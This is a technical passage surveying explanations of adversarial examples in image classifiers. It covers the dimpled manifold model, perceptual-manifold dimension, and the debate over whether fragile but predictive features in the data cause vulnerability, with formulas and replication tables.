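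In other comparisons, ordinary networks fall much further short of the limit. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that covers 1% of MNIST digits and lies an average distance of 6.59 from a digit, while the errors of an ordinary convolutional network were only 1.3 away. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues estimated that a change of at most 10% of an image's length must be enough to alter the label of a quarter of images. A change of only 0.02% was enough for an ordinary wide convolutional network, and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, answers "likely not by itself" to the question of whether concentration explains adversarial examples in practice.

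### The dimpled manifold model

If photographs occupy only a thin part of image space, training barely constrains how a network classifies the rest. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that networks use this freedom in placing the boundary between classes. If photographs from two classes are pictured as red and blue dots on a sheet of paper floating in a room, the boundary in their model lies almost flat against the sheet, dipping just below the red dots and rising just above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls we might expect between the red and blue areas.

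Training produces this shape in two phases. The boundary first moves close to the sheet as a whole (clinging), then bends slightly around individual training images (dimpling). Adversarial training makes these dimples deeper. In ordinary training, shallow dimples are enough to separate neighbouring images because the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the sheet, and no training images lie off the sheet where they would make this steepness increase the loss. An attacker therefore has to move an image only a tiny distance off the sheet to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the directions in which real images differ.

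The model also accounts for the network that learned from adversarial images with wrong labels. Suppose the original boundary runs just below the cat images. The attack pushes each one through the boundary, and the new training set labels the shifted image "dog". If the second network's boundary runs just above the shifted images, it is about where the first one was, and the original cat images are again on the cat side.

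To test the model, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and rebuild it. Compared with an unrestricted PGD attack on CIFAR-10, an attack restricted to directions along the sheet had to move an image 6.2 times as far, while one restricted to perpendicular directions had to move it only 1% farther.

Chance explains much of this difference. The sheet had 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so a random gradient would lie almost entirely off it. In a nearly linear network, such a gradient would make the attack along the sheet $\sqrt{3072/128}$, or 4.9, times as long. The same calculation gives 6.5 for ImageNet, where the measured ratio was 5.7, and 7.0 for MNIST, where it was 3.6. Only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive to perpendicular changes than chance would predict. The autoencoder was also crude, since its reconstructions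 of CIFAR-10 images were 7.88 away from the originals on average, while the adversarial examples were about 0.3 away.

Adversarial examples don't have to leave the sheet either, because Gilmer's team found them on the sphere that held the data. Shamir's team named transfer as the main problem their model leaves unsolved.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the dimension of the network's own class regions matters more than the dimension of the images. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to it:

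$$\text{PM}_c=\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\}.$$

To sample from this set, they started with random noise, with each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They adjusted the noise step by step along the gradient that raises the probability of class $c$, clipped any value that left the allowed range, and stopped once the probability passed 0.9. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated the set's dimension in two ways.

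The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along perpendicular directions:

$$d_{\text{PR}}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if the samples vary along a single line and $D$ if they vary equally in every direction. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. In a region of dimension $d$, the probability that this ratio is below $r$ is $1-r^{-d}$, so ratios close to 1 indicate a high dimension. The number of samples the method needs grows exponentially with $d$, so for perceptual manifolds it gives only a lower bound.

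| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, network | Participation ratio, natural images | Two-neighbour estimate, network | Two-neighbour estimate, natural images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| Most robust networks, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 | at least 150 | about 24 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
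| CLIP, captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

Salvatore's team call the gap between networks and natural images "exponential misalignment", because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, has no fixed classes, so the team sampled images whose match with a caption scored at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 with a vague caption. The samples looked like noise in every case. For the control caption "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", the region's dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that for real captions. The cause of these large regions therefore does not depend on the caption having a meaning, or on convolution, since the version of CLIP in this test was a transformer.

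To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the perceptual manifold as a solid ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$. Both its centre and the starting image are random points in the cube. The expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R_{\text{eff}}\Big\}^2,$$

where $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no thickness. Each of them contributes 1/6, the expected squared difference between two random values between 0 and 1. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own directions if we treat it as a ball. In simulations with radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 when $d$ reached 3,072.

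If the hypothesis is right, networks with smaller perceptual manifolds should be more robust, and random images should lie farther from those manifolds. Salvatore's team found both trends in 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to above 70%, and again on ImageNet. In the most robust networks, a few classes had participation ratios between 80 and 140, and some samples from those classes were recognizable as a horse, a dog or a deer even though the search had started from noise.

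### Whether high dimension explains fragility or restates it

The trend across the 18 networks is a correlation, so adversarial training could increase robustness and shrink the perceptual manifolds without the shrinkage causing the robustness. A direct test would shrink the manifolds by some other method and then attack the network, but nobody had trained any of these networks for that purpose. One of the networks reached a robust accuracy of 43.2% with participation ratios ranging from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so a network can become much more robust while some of its manifolds keep almost their full dimension.

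The sampling method also complicates the result. A million images of pure random noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's size and about 131,000 at ImageNet's. The figures for ordinary networks are almost the same, because a tiny adjustment to the noise makes such a network confident and leaves the samples nearly pure noise. The high dimension is then another sign of the fact it was supposed to explain, that small changes can produce any label. Repeating the search from natural images for one class, trucks, gave slightly shorter distances that correlated strongly with those from noise, but this check did not cover dimension.

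A region's dimension is also different from its size. A network's probabilities change continuously, so if its confidence about an image is above 90%, it stays above 90% throughout some small ball around that image. A ball in this space has 3,072 dimensions, so strictly speaking every perceptual manifold does too, even in a robust network. The set of images that people see as a cat also has 3,072 dimensions, because people still see a cat when every pixel has faint noise. A set of natural photographs leaves out these noisy images, so it is not quite the human counterpart of a perceptual manifold.

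How close a region comes to every image depends on how far it extends in each direction, which the participation ratio does not measure. Shrinking all the samples towards their average by a factor of 100 would leave the ratio unchanged. In the ellipsoid formula, if $R_{\text{eff}}$ is 1, raising $d$ from 20 to 3,072 reduces the squared distance only from 509 to 468. Even the simulated squared distance of 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the 8/255 budget allows.

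An earlier study that shares two authors with this one found the opposite trend. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) ran gradient searches within random flat slices of image space. They recorded how many dimensions a slice needed before the search could find an image that the network assigned to a chosen class with 50% confidence. If a slice of few dimensions is enough, the class region must have many. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks again had regions of more than 3,000 dimensions, but the networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and other image corruptions. Both results can be true, since the studies used different measures and a network that resists noise may not resist attack. Together, they rule out the claim that smaller regions make a network more robust in every sense.

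The 2026 study still shows an effect of adversarial training that robust accuracy does not measure. The training corrects a network only within small balls around photographs, but it also shrinks the class regions far away, among images of pure noise. It can even make a search that starts from noise end in a recognizable horse. Counting dimensions does not show which patterns the search adds to the noise, or whether those patterns also help the network classify real photographs.

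## The explanation from predictive but fragile patterns in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the patterns an attack adds to an image are often ones that help a network classify ordinary photographs. A classifier is trained only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that predicts the label, whether that is a tail, a pair of ears or something people can't see. Some of these patterns are so faint that a tiny change to the pixels reverses them, which changes the classifier's answer.

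Alternatively, a network may respond strongly to patterns that are unrelated to the label on new images, perhaps because it overfitted its training set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* that better training might then remove the fault without any loss of accuracy. If the fragile patterns are useful, however, a network that stops using them may become less accurate.

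### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The formal definitions cover two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is ρ-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label on natural images:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho.$$

It is γ-robustly useful, for some $\gamma>0$, if the correlation survives the worst change that the attacker can make to each image:

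$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma,$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for $\gamma=0$. The attacker can make it point, on average, to the wrong class.

A classifier in this framework adds up its features with weights $w_f$ and a constant $b$, and predicts the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the activations that feed the last linear layer. The simplest training loss is

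$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[y\Big(b+\sum_f w_f f(x)\Big)\Big].$$

If the two classes are equally common, the constant drops out of the formula and each feature lowers the loss in proportion to its usefulness, regardless of its robustness. Adversarial training, by contrast, penalizes weight on features that the attacker can reverse.

### Ten thousand weak pixels

The framework grew out of a model in Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and each one contains a trace of the label buried in noise:

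$$x_i = 0.03\,y + n_i,$$

where the $n_i$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The sign of a single pixel matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But averaging 10,000 pixels shrinks the noise to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.01$, while the signal stays at 0.03. The average is then three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign is right for 99.9% of images.

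An attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.06 against the label changes the signal from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time, although each pixel has moved by only 6% of its noise level. In terms of the definitions, the attack changes the scaled average's correlation with the label from 0.95 to −0.95.

The arithmetic is the same as in Goodfellow's linear argument, but here the weights are the right ones to learn. A signal of $3/\sqrt{d}$ per pixel is enough for 99.9% accuracy with $d$ pixels, so a classifier with more pixels can succeed using weaker and more fragile evidence.

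Tsipras and colleagues also include one strong pixel, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Its values are +1 and −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign. The strong and weak pixels indicate opposite labels in about 5% of clean images, where the weak pixels are nearly always right, and in about 95% of attacked images, where the strong pixel is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these two cases, because the attack gives the weak pixels exactly the distribution they have in the other class.

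A classifier therefore needs one policy for all disagreements. If it sides with the strong pixel in a share $q$ of them, its clean error rate is about $0.05q$ and its robust accuracy is about $0.95q$, or 19 times the error rate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that no classifier can exceed this ratio, so one with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, however much training data it has. A classifier that relies on the strong pixel alone gets 95% on both measures. For a slightly stronger signal, Tsipras and colleagues also prove that ordinary training gives a linear classifier above 99% accuracy on clean images and below 1% under attack, while adversarial training puts all the weight on the strong pixel.

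The model may explain why defended networks lose clean accuracy. In the team's CIFAR-10 experiments, clean accuracy was 92.2% after ordinary training and 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% after adversarial training with ℓ∞ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. But a shortage of training data could cause a similar drop, and the noise in real photographs is not independent from pixel to pixel.

Linear classifiers that separate 5s from 7s in MNIST behaved much like the model. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels that hardly correlated with the label, while adversarial training used only pixels whose correlation exceeded a threshold set by the budget. An ordinary classifier given just a few of the most strongly correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one. But weak correlations also arise by chance in any finite training set, so weight on weakly correlated pixels does not prove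 that they help predict the label on new images.

### A training set filtered through a robust network

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on new images by changing the training data but not the training method. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which merges some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect. They limited the ℓ2 size of the perturbations to 0.5 and 3, respectively. A perturbation at either limit changes each colour value by about 2/255 if it is spread evenly over the image.

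For the "robustified" training set, they wanted images that contained only the features a robust network uses. They built each one as follows:

1. Train a ResNet-50 adversarially, and let $g(x)$ be the activations that feed its last layer.
2. Take a training image $x$ with label $y$, and pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Adjust the starting image by gradient descent, for 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10, until its activations are close to $g(x)$.
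4. Store the result with the label $y$.

The starting image is unrelated to $y$, so whatever remains of it should not help predict the label. This assumes that the adjustment does not change features the robust network does not use. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network in step 1. The control images still look like their random starting images, so most appear to have the wrong label.

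They then trained new networks on these images by ordinary training and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified, starting from photographs | ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
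| Robustified, starting from noise | ordinary | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Control, starting from photographs | ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Control, starting from noise | ordinary | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images was partly robust, unlike one trained the same way on the original images. At the smaller budget, this partial robustness persisted against attacks of up to 2,500 steps. The results were the same when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the images, so the images do not simply encode the first network's weights. The team also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet but published those accuracies only as a bar chart.

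Networks trained on the robustified images are much less robust than adversarially trained ones. Ilyas and colleagues attributed part of the gap to the difference between the filtered images and real ones. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was about 62% on a robustified test set and 48% on the standard one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) replicated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks and found a wider gap. The network trained on robustified images had 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at the usual budget of 8/255, where the adversarially trained network had 61.6%.

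### Training on mislabelled adversarial images

The second experiment tests whether a network can learn from fragile patterns alone. For each original training image, the team chose a target class $t$, then ran 100 steps of PGD to make an ordinarily trained network classify the image as $t$ without exceeding the budget. They stored the altered image with the label $t$. To a person, the resulting training set looks like the original with the wrong labels.

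They chose the target in two ways. In the random-target version, $t$ is equally likely to be any class, so the object in the picture gives no information about the label. In the fixed-target version, $t$ is always the next class in the list, so on CIFAR-10 every cat gets the label "deer" and every deer the label "dog".

A new network then learned from these images by ordinary training and took the original test, with unaltered photographs and correct labels. The table gives its accuracy, along with Crawford's replication:

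| Training set | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Fixed target | 43.7% | 33.4% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10% accuracy. A network trained only on cats labelled "deer" and deer labelled "dog" could still classify many real cats as cats. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, accuracy was 55% for the random-target version and 44% for the fixed-target version, so the result does not depend on peculiarities of the standard test images.

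The 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is hard to compare with the CIFAR-10 result because the dataset is imbalanced. Dogs account for 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if each of those classes has the same number of test images. A network could not have learned to do this from the fixed-target images, however, because every dog in them has another class's label.

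Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the attack must have added patterns that predict the target class on ordinary images too. If the perturbations had used only patterns unrelated to real photographs, the new networks would have learned those patterns and failed the test. The conclusion also conflicts with the boundary-tilting account, because Tanay and Griffin's tilted classifier puts weight on a direction that carries no information about the label. A second classifier would learn nothing useful from perturbations along that direction.

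### Why the fixed-target version is the stricter test

In the random-target version, a network might learn partly from robust features. Engstrom and colleagues explain how with a feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attack can shift by at most 0.1. Nobody would call it fragile. With random labels and no attack, it has zero correlation with the label, but the attack pushes it slightly towards the assigned class:

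- cats labelled "cat" have a value of 1.1, and cats labelled "dog" have 0.9;
- dogs labelled "cat" have a value of −0.9, and dogs labelled "dog" have −1.1.

The feature now averages +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for images labelled "dog". A network could learn this weak correlation and then use the feature, at full strength, to classify real photographs, in which case its success would not be evidence about fragile patterns.

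The fixed-target version rules this out. Every cat is labeled "dog" and has a feature value of 0.9, and every dog is labeled "cat" and has a feature value of −0.9. A network that learns from this feature misclassifies every real cat and dog. Only features that the attack has reversed can point to the correct class.

The fixed-target images also show which kind of feature a network relies on when the two conflict. The network trained on them gave the true class for 43.7% of test images and the next class in the list, which the visible objects in the training images would have taught it to give, for 16.2%. When the team built the images with an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. Perturbations within the same size limit can reverse little in a robust network, so the new network had little to learn from except the visible objects and their wrong labels. Random targets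 with the same robust network gave 25.2% accuracy, which is above chance and consistent with the leakage that Engstrom and colleagues describe.

Two independent researchers who were sceptical at first, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, reproduced these results (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*). Goh also measured the leakage and found that it contributed a little to the random-target result, but found no sign of it in the fixed-target result.

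Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of medical images. The new network scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where chance is 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where chance is 50%. Leakage may have raised these scores, since the study did not include a fixed-target version.

In the medical study, a network with ordinary training scored 88.6% on the tissue slides, and one with adversarial training scored 76.1%. When the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed their contrast, the average scores fell to 24.9% and 45.8%, respectively. Patterns that help on clean slides from the same source may therefore fail under everyday changes as well as deliberate attacks, although adversarial training could also change a network in other ways.

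### Transfer between networks

If fragile patterns belong to the data, networks trained separately on the same kind of images should learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that reverses those patterns should fool all the networks. In the example with 10,000 weak pixels, every accurate classifier has to rely on them, so the same shift of 0.06 fools every one. This account also explains why perturbations built on an ordinary network barely affected Mądry's adversarially trained network, which had learned not to rely on such patterns.

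Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five architectures. They trained each on the fixed-target images built with a ResNet-50 and used its accuracy on the ordinary test set to measure how well it learned the ResNet's fragile patterns. They also trained each architecture on the original images and measured how often the ResNet's adversarial examples fooled it. The architectures that learned best from the fixed-target images were also the easiest to fool, both when any wrong answer counted and when the attack had to produce a chosen class. This evidence is limited to five architectures and one source network. Consistent with this pattern, Nakkiran (2019) found that a new network learns nothing about real images from adversarial examples built so that they do not transfer.

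Newer measurements suggest that ordinarily trained networks share fewer fragile patterns than this account implies. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), PGD perturbations transferred weakly between ordinarily trained classifiers but more strongly between adversarially trained ones, even across architectures. Perhaps the data contain many fragile patterns and each ordinarily trained network learns a different subset, while adversarial training leaves fewer to learn. The lack of transfer between ResNets and vision transformers also fits this explanation, and Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that some patterns may be learnable only by certain architectures.

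### The Gaussian model

To make the idea of a fragile feature precise, Ilyas and colleagues analysed a problem with two bell-shaped clouds of points. Points with label $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the points vary in each direction. A learner that fits both by maximum likelihood predicts

$$\operatorname{sign}\big(x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu\big).$$

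The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives large weights to directions in which the points vary little. It also defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step in each direction relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The limit on the attacker's changes uses ordinary ℓ2 distance, which treats all directions alike. A step in a direction where the data vary little can therefore be short in ℓ2 distance but long in the Mahalanobis distance the classifier has learned.

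In a two-coordinate example, the class means are ±1 in the first coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and ±0.1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The second coordinate is the better predictor because its class means lie five standard deviations from the midpoint, compared with two for the first. A linear classifier that weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance gives them weights of 1/0.25 = 4 and 0.1/0.0004 = 250. A point at the centre of the positive class then has a score of 4 × 1 + 250 × 0.1 = 29, and a step of length 0.12 is enough to bring that to zero, where the predicted class changes. If the classifier used only the first coordinate, the step would have to be of length 1, but the classifier would misclassify 2.3% of clean points.

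The paper's first theorem measures the mismatch for any number of dimensions. It considers an attacker who pays a cost for the squared length of the perturbation, at a rate $C$. If the variances in the $d$ directions are $\sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_d^2$, the attack raises the learner's loss by

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\frac{C\sigma_i^2}{C\sigma_i^2-1}\right)^2-d,$$

provided that every $C\sigma_i^2$ is greater than 1. With two directions and $C\sigma^2$ equal to 5.5 in both, the increase is about 1. If the values are 9.9 and 1.1, which have the same total, it is about 120. For a fixed total variance, the increase is smallest when all directions vary equally, so that the data's distance and the attacker's agree up to scale. The loss here measures how improbable a point looks under its own class. It is not the error rate, and the distance between the classes does not enter the formula at all.

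The second theorem describes what robust training learns. The estimated mean stays correct, but for small budgets the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma+\tfrac14\Sigma^2},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ goes to zero with the budget. At a budget of zero, this is just $\Sigma$. A larger budget adds variance in every direction, as if the learner thought the data noisier than they are, and this matters most where the true variance is tiny. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.01 in the two-coordinate case, the weights change from 4 and 250 to about 3.7 and 8.2. The step needed to reach the boundary from a class centre grows from 0.12 to 0.50, while clean accuracy falls from almost perfect to 99.2%.

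A third theorem shows that, in the worst case over possible class means, the robust classifier's gradient aligns more closely with the line between the two means. This matches the finding by Tsipras and colleagues that the gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other visible structure, while those of ordinary networks look like noise.

In this model, a direction is fragile only relative to the norm that limits the attacker. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because people choose a norm that roughly matches what they can see, while a classifier fits the distances in its data. They interpret adversarial training as a way to impose that norm on the classifier.

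### What Ilyas and colleagues conclude and what they leave open

The paper describes adversarial vulnerability as "a direct result of our models' sensitivity to well-generalizing features in the data", though a footnote allows for other causes. Engstrom and colleagues later clarified that adversarial examples can also be bugs, produced by overfitting or high dimension, and that the dataset is not solely responsible, because a network need not learn every predictive pattern in it.

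They conclude that attacks such as PGD often work by reversing patterns that help classify real images, so fixing other faults in networks will not eliminate adversarial examples. They also conclude that no standard part of training, such as gradient descent or the ResNet design, makes a network vulnerable on every dataset, since networks trained the same way on the robustified images were somewhat robust. They add that an explanation of an ordinary network's decisions cannot be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people while the network depends on patterns that people cannot see.

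Robustness and accuracy can conflict in their framework, but they don't have to. The team gives a two-dimensional example in which one boundary separates the classes perfectly and robustly, yet ordinary training settles on another that is equally accurate but fragile. People may be a real example of a classifier that is both accurate and robust. If so, the task doesn't require fragile patterns, and networks use them because training never discourages it.

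The definition of a useful, non-robust feature is broader than intended. Goh pointed out that it can include the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one, although the fragile part predicts nothing. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but argue that such mixtures cannot explain their fixed-target result. The attack would reverse only the useless part, leaving the useful part paired with the wrong label, and the new network would fail on real images. They leave a more precise definition to later work, and their experiments do not identify the predictive patterns in photographs.

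## Whether the fragile patterns are real features of the data

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that attacks add patterns of the target class to an image and that these patterns also help to classify ordinary photographs. In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on their paper, with their replies. Engstrom and colleagues reported that none of the commenters' attempts to replicate the experiments failed, so the argument has mostly been about what the results mean. A network might learn the true classes from mislabelled images for some other reason, or fragile patterns might explain only some adversarial examples.

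### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, tried to fool one network without using anything that other networks had learned. Suppose an attacker wants a network $f$ to label a dog as a plane. Planes usually appear against blue skies, so PGD may make the picture slightly bluer, which would push other networks towards "plane" as well. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design and minimized

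$$L(f,x,y_{\text{target}})+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y),$$

where $y$ is the true label. The attack now has to fool $f$ while the other ten networks keep giving the right answer.

Nakkiran tested the perturbations on a newly trained network outside the ten, then used them to repeat the fixed-target experiment. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the relabelled images classified ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and how often it assigned them the next class in the list.

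| Attack | Success on the original network | Success on a new network | True class after relabelled training | Next class after relabelled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

After ordinary PGD, the retrained network found the true class more often than the 10% expected by chance. After Nakkiran's attack it almost never did, and mostly gave the answer that the visible objects and their wrong labels had taught it. (The ℓ2 budget is five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used, so those rows are not comparable with their 43.7%.)

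This result is harder to interpret because the extra term in the loss rewards changes that push the other ten networks towards classifying the image as "dog". The perturbation may therefore contain some plane patterns that stronger dog patterns outweigh. Nakkiran also mentions a variant that steers the ten networks away from "plane" instead of towards "dog". It works well when perturbations are kept small, but Nakkiran gives no retraining results for it.

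Nakkiran's adversarial images do not transfer to other models, and a classifier trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such images exist, and argue that they strengthen the link between transfer and useful features. The original study found across five architectures that adversarial images transferred more often to the architectures that learned more from them, and Nakkiran's images fit that trend.

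Nakkiran also built a dataset that has no fragile patterns but still produces a fragile network. Each image is either all white (every value +1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the images, wrong labels included, a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image. The network's output has to change very steeply to fit a mislabelled white image surrounded by correctly labelled ones, and Nakkiran suggests that this steepness makes the network fragile.

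The formal definition of a non-robust feature does not separate the two cases. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because any robust feature can be made fragile by changing its values only on images that never occur naturally but lie close to ones that do. The new feature predicts the label exactly as well as the old one, but an attacker can reverse it, so even the black and white squares have non-robust features by this definition.

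Nakkiran also pointed out that the original result implies a way to sabotage training data. In the fixed-target experiment, cats perturbed towards "deer" and labelled "deer" helped to teach a network to recognize deer. If the same perturbed images keep their correct label, "cat", the network learns to classify deer as cats, and its answers for the other classes shift in the same way. An attacker who changes each CIFAR-10 training image by an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 could therefore make the trained network classify cats as birds and dogs as deer, with a success rate of 43.7% over all classes, even though every training label is correct.

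### Robust features that leak into the relabelled images

A network could also learn the true classes from faint traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with the ten features of a robust linear classifier, one for each CIFAR-10 class. Because the features are linear, Goh could verify by direct calculation that they stay useful under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.25. Goh then trained a linear classifier on only these ten features of the relabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs.

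The linear model scored 23.5% with random targets, well above the chance level of 10%. Goh compares this with 88%, but that appears to be the accuracy Ilyas and colleagues reported for Restricted ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 figure was 63.3%, so leakage could account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. The share may be larger still, since a deep network could pick up robust features that a linear model misses.

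With fixed targets, the score was 6.8%, which is below chance. Robust features in those images indicate the wrong class, as intended, so they cannot explain how the retrained network reached 43.7%.

Goh also looked for examples of fragile features in linear classifiers that separate CIFAR-10's trucks from its frogs. Let $a$ be a direction of length 1 in pixel space, and let $\sigma_a$ be the standard deviation of the images along it. The feature is $f(x)=a\cdot x/\sigma_a$, and its correlation with the label under an ℓ2 attack is

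$$\mathbb{E}\big[y f(x)\big]-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma_a}.$$

An attack does the most damage in directions along which images hardly vary. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) reports that the directions made up of fine detail were the most fragile but also the least useful. No single direction was both fragile and strongly predictive, but adding up many weak, fragile directions, each with the sign that matched the label, produced a feature that was both.

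This is how the classifier with ten thousand weak pixels works. It may also explain why people can't see the pattern, which could be spread thinly over a lot of fine detail. Another comment in the *Distill* discussion showed that networks can learn to classify from fine detail alone. Engstrom and colleagues regard this as another example of useful patterns that look meaningless to people.

### Learning from another network's mistakes

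Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbing the images. Wallace trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, relabelled all 50,000 training images with its predictions, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

Wallace's explanation is distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs. The wrong labels are not random, because a trained network produced them using patterns that often give the right answer. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs. It may label a horse in a field "frog", and a second network that learns the same association from this mistake will correctly label many real frogs.

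The training images can even come from a different task. Wallace used a digit classifier to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be an "8", and trained a new network on them. Without training on any digits, the new network classified 91% of MNIST correctly. In another test, Wallace trained a small network on 32 random points in a plane with random labels, then trained a second one on adversarial examples built from the first. The second network gave 23 of the 32 original points their original labels. Random labels have no pattern that generalizes, so the second network learned roughly where the first one had put its boundary.

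Wallace concludes that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from errors. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they had claimed feature distillation all along, and that a second network can do well on new photographs only if the features it inherits are useful. The 32-point example doesn't test this, because Wallace scored the second network on the points that the first had memorized. Engstrom and colleagues also cite Nakkiran's perturbed images, which the first network also classifies with their assigned labels, yet a network trained on them learns almost nothing about the true classes. Distillation alone therefore cannot explain why a network can learn the true classes from PGD perturbations but not from Nakkiran's.

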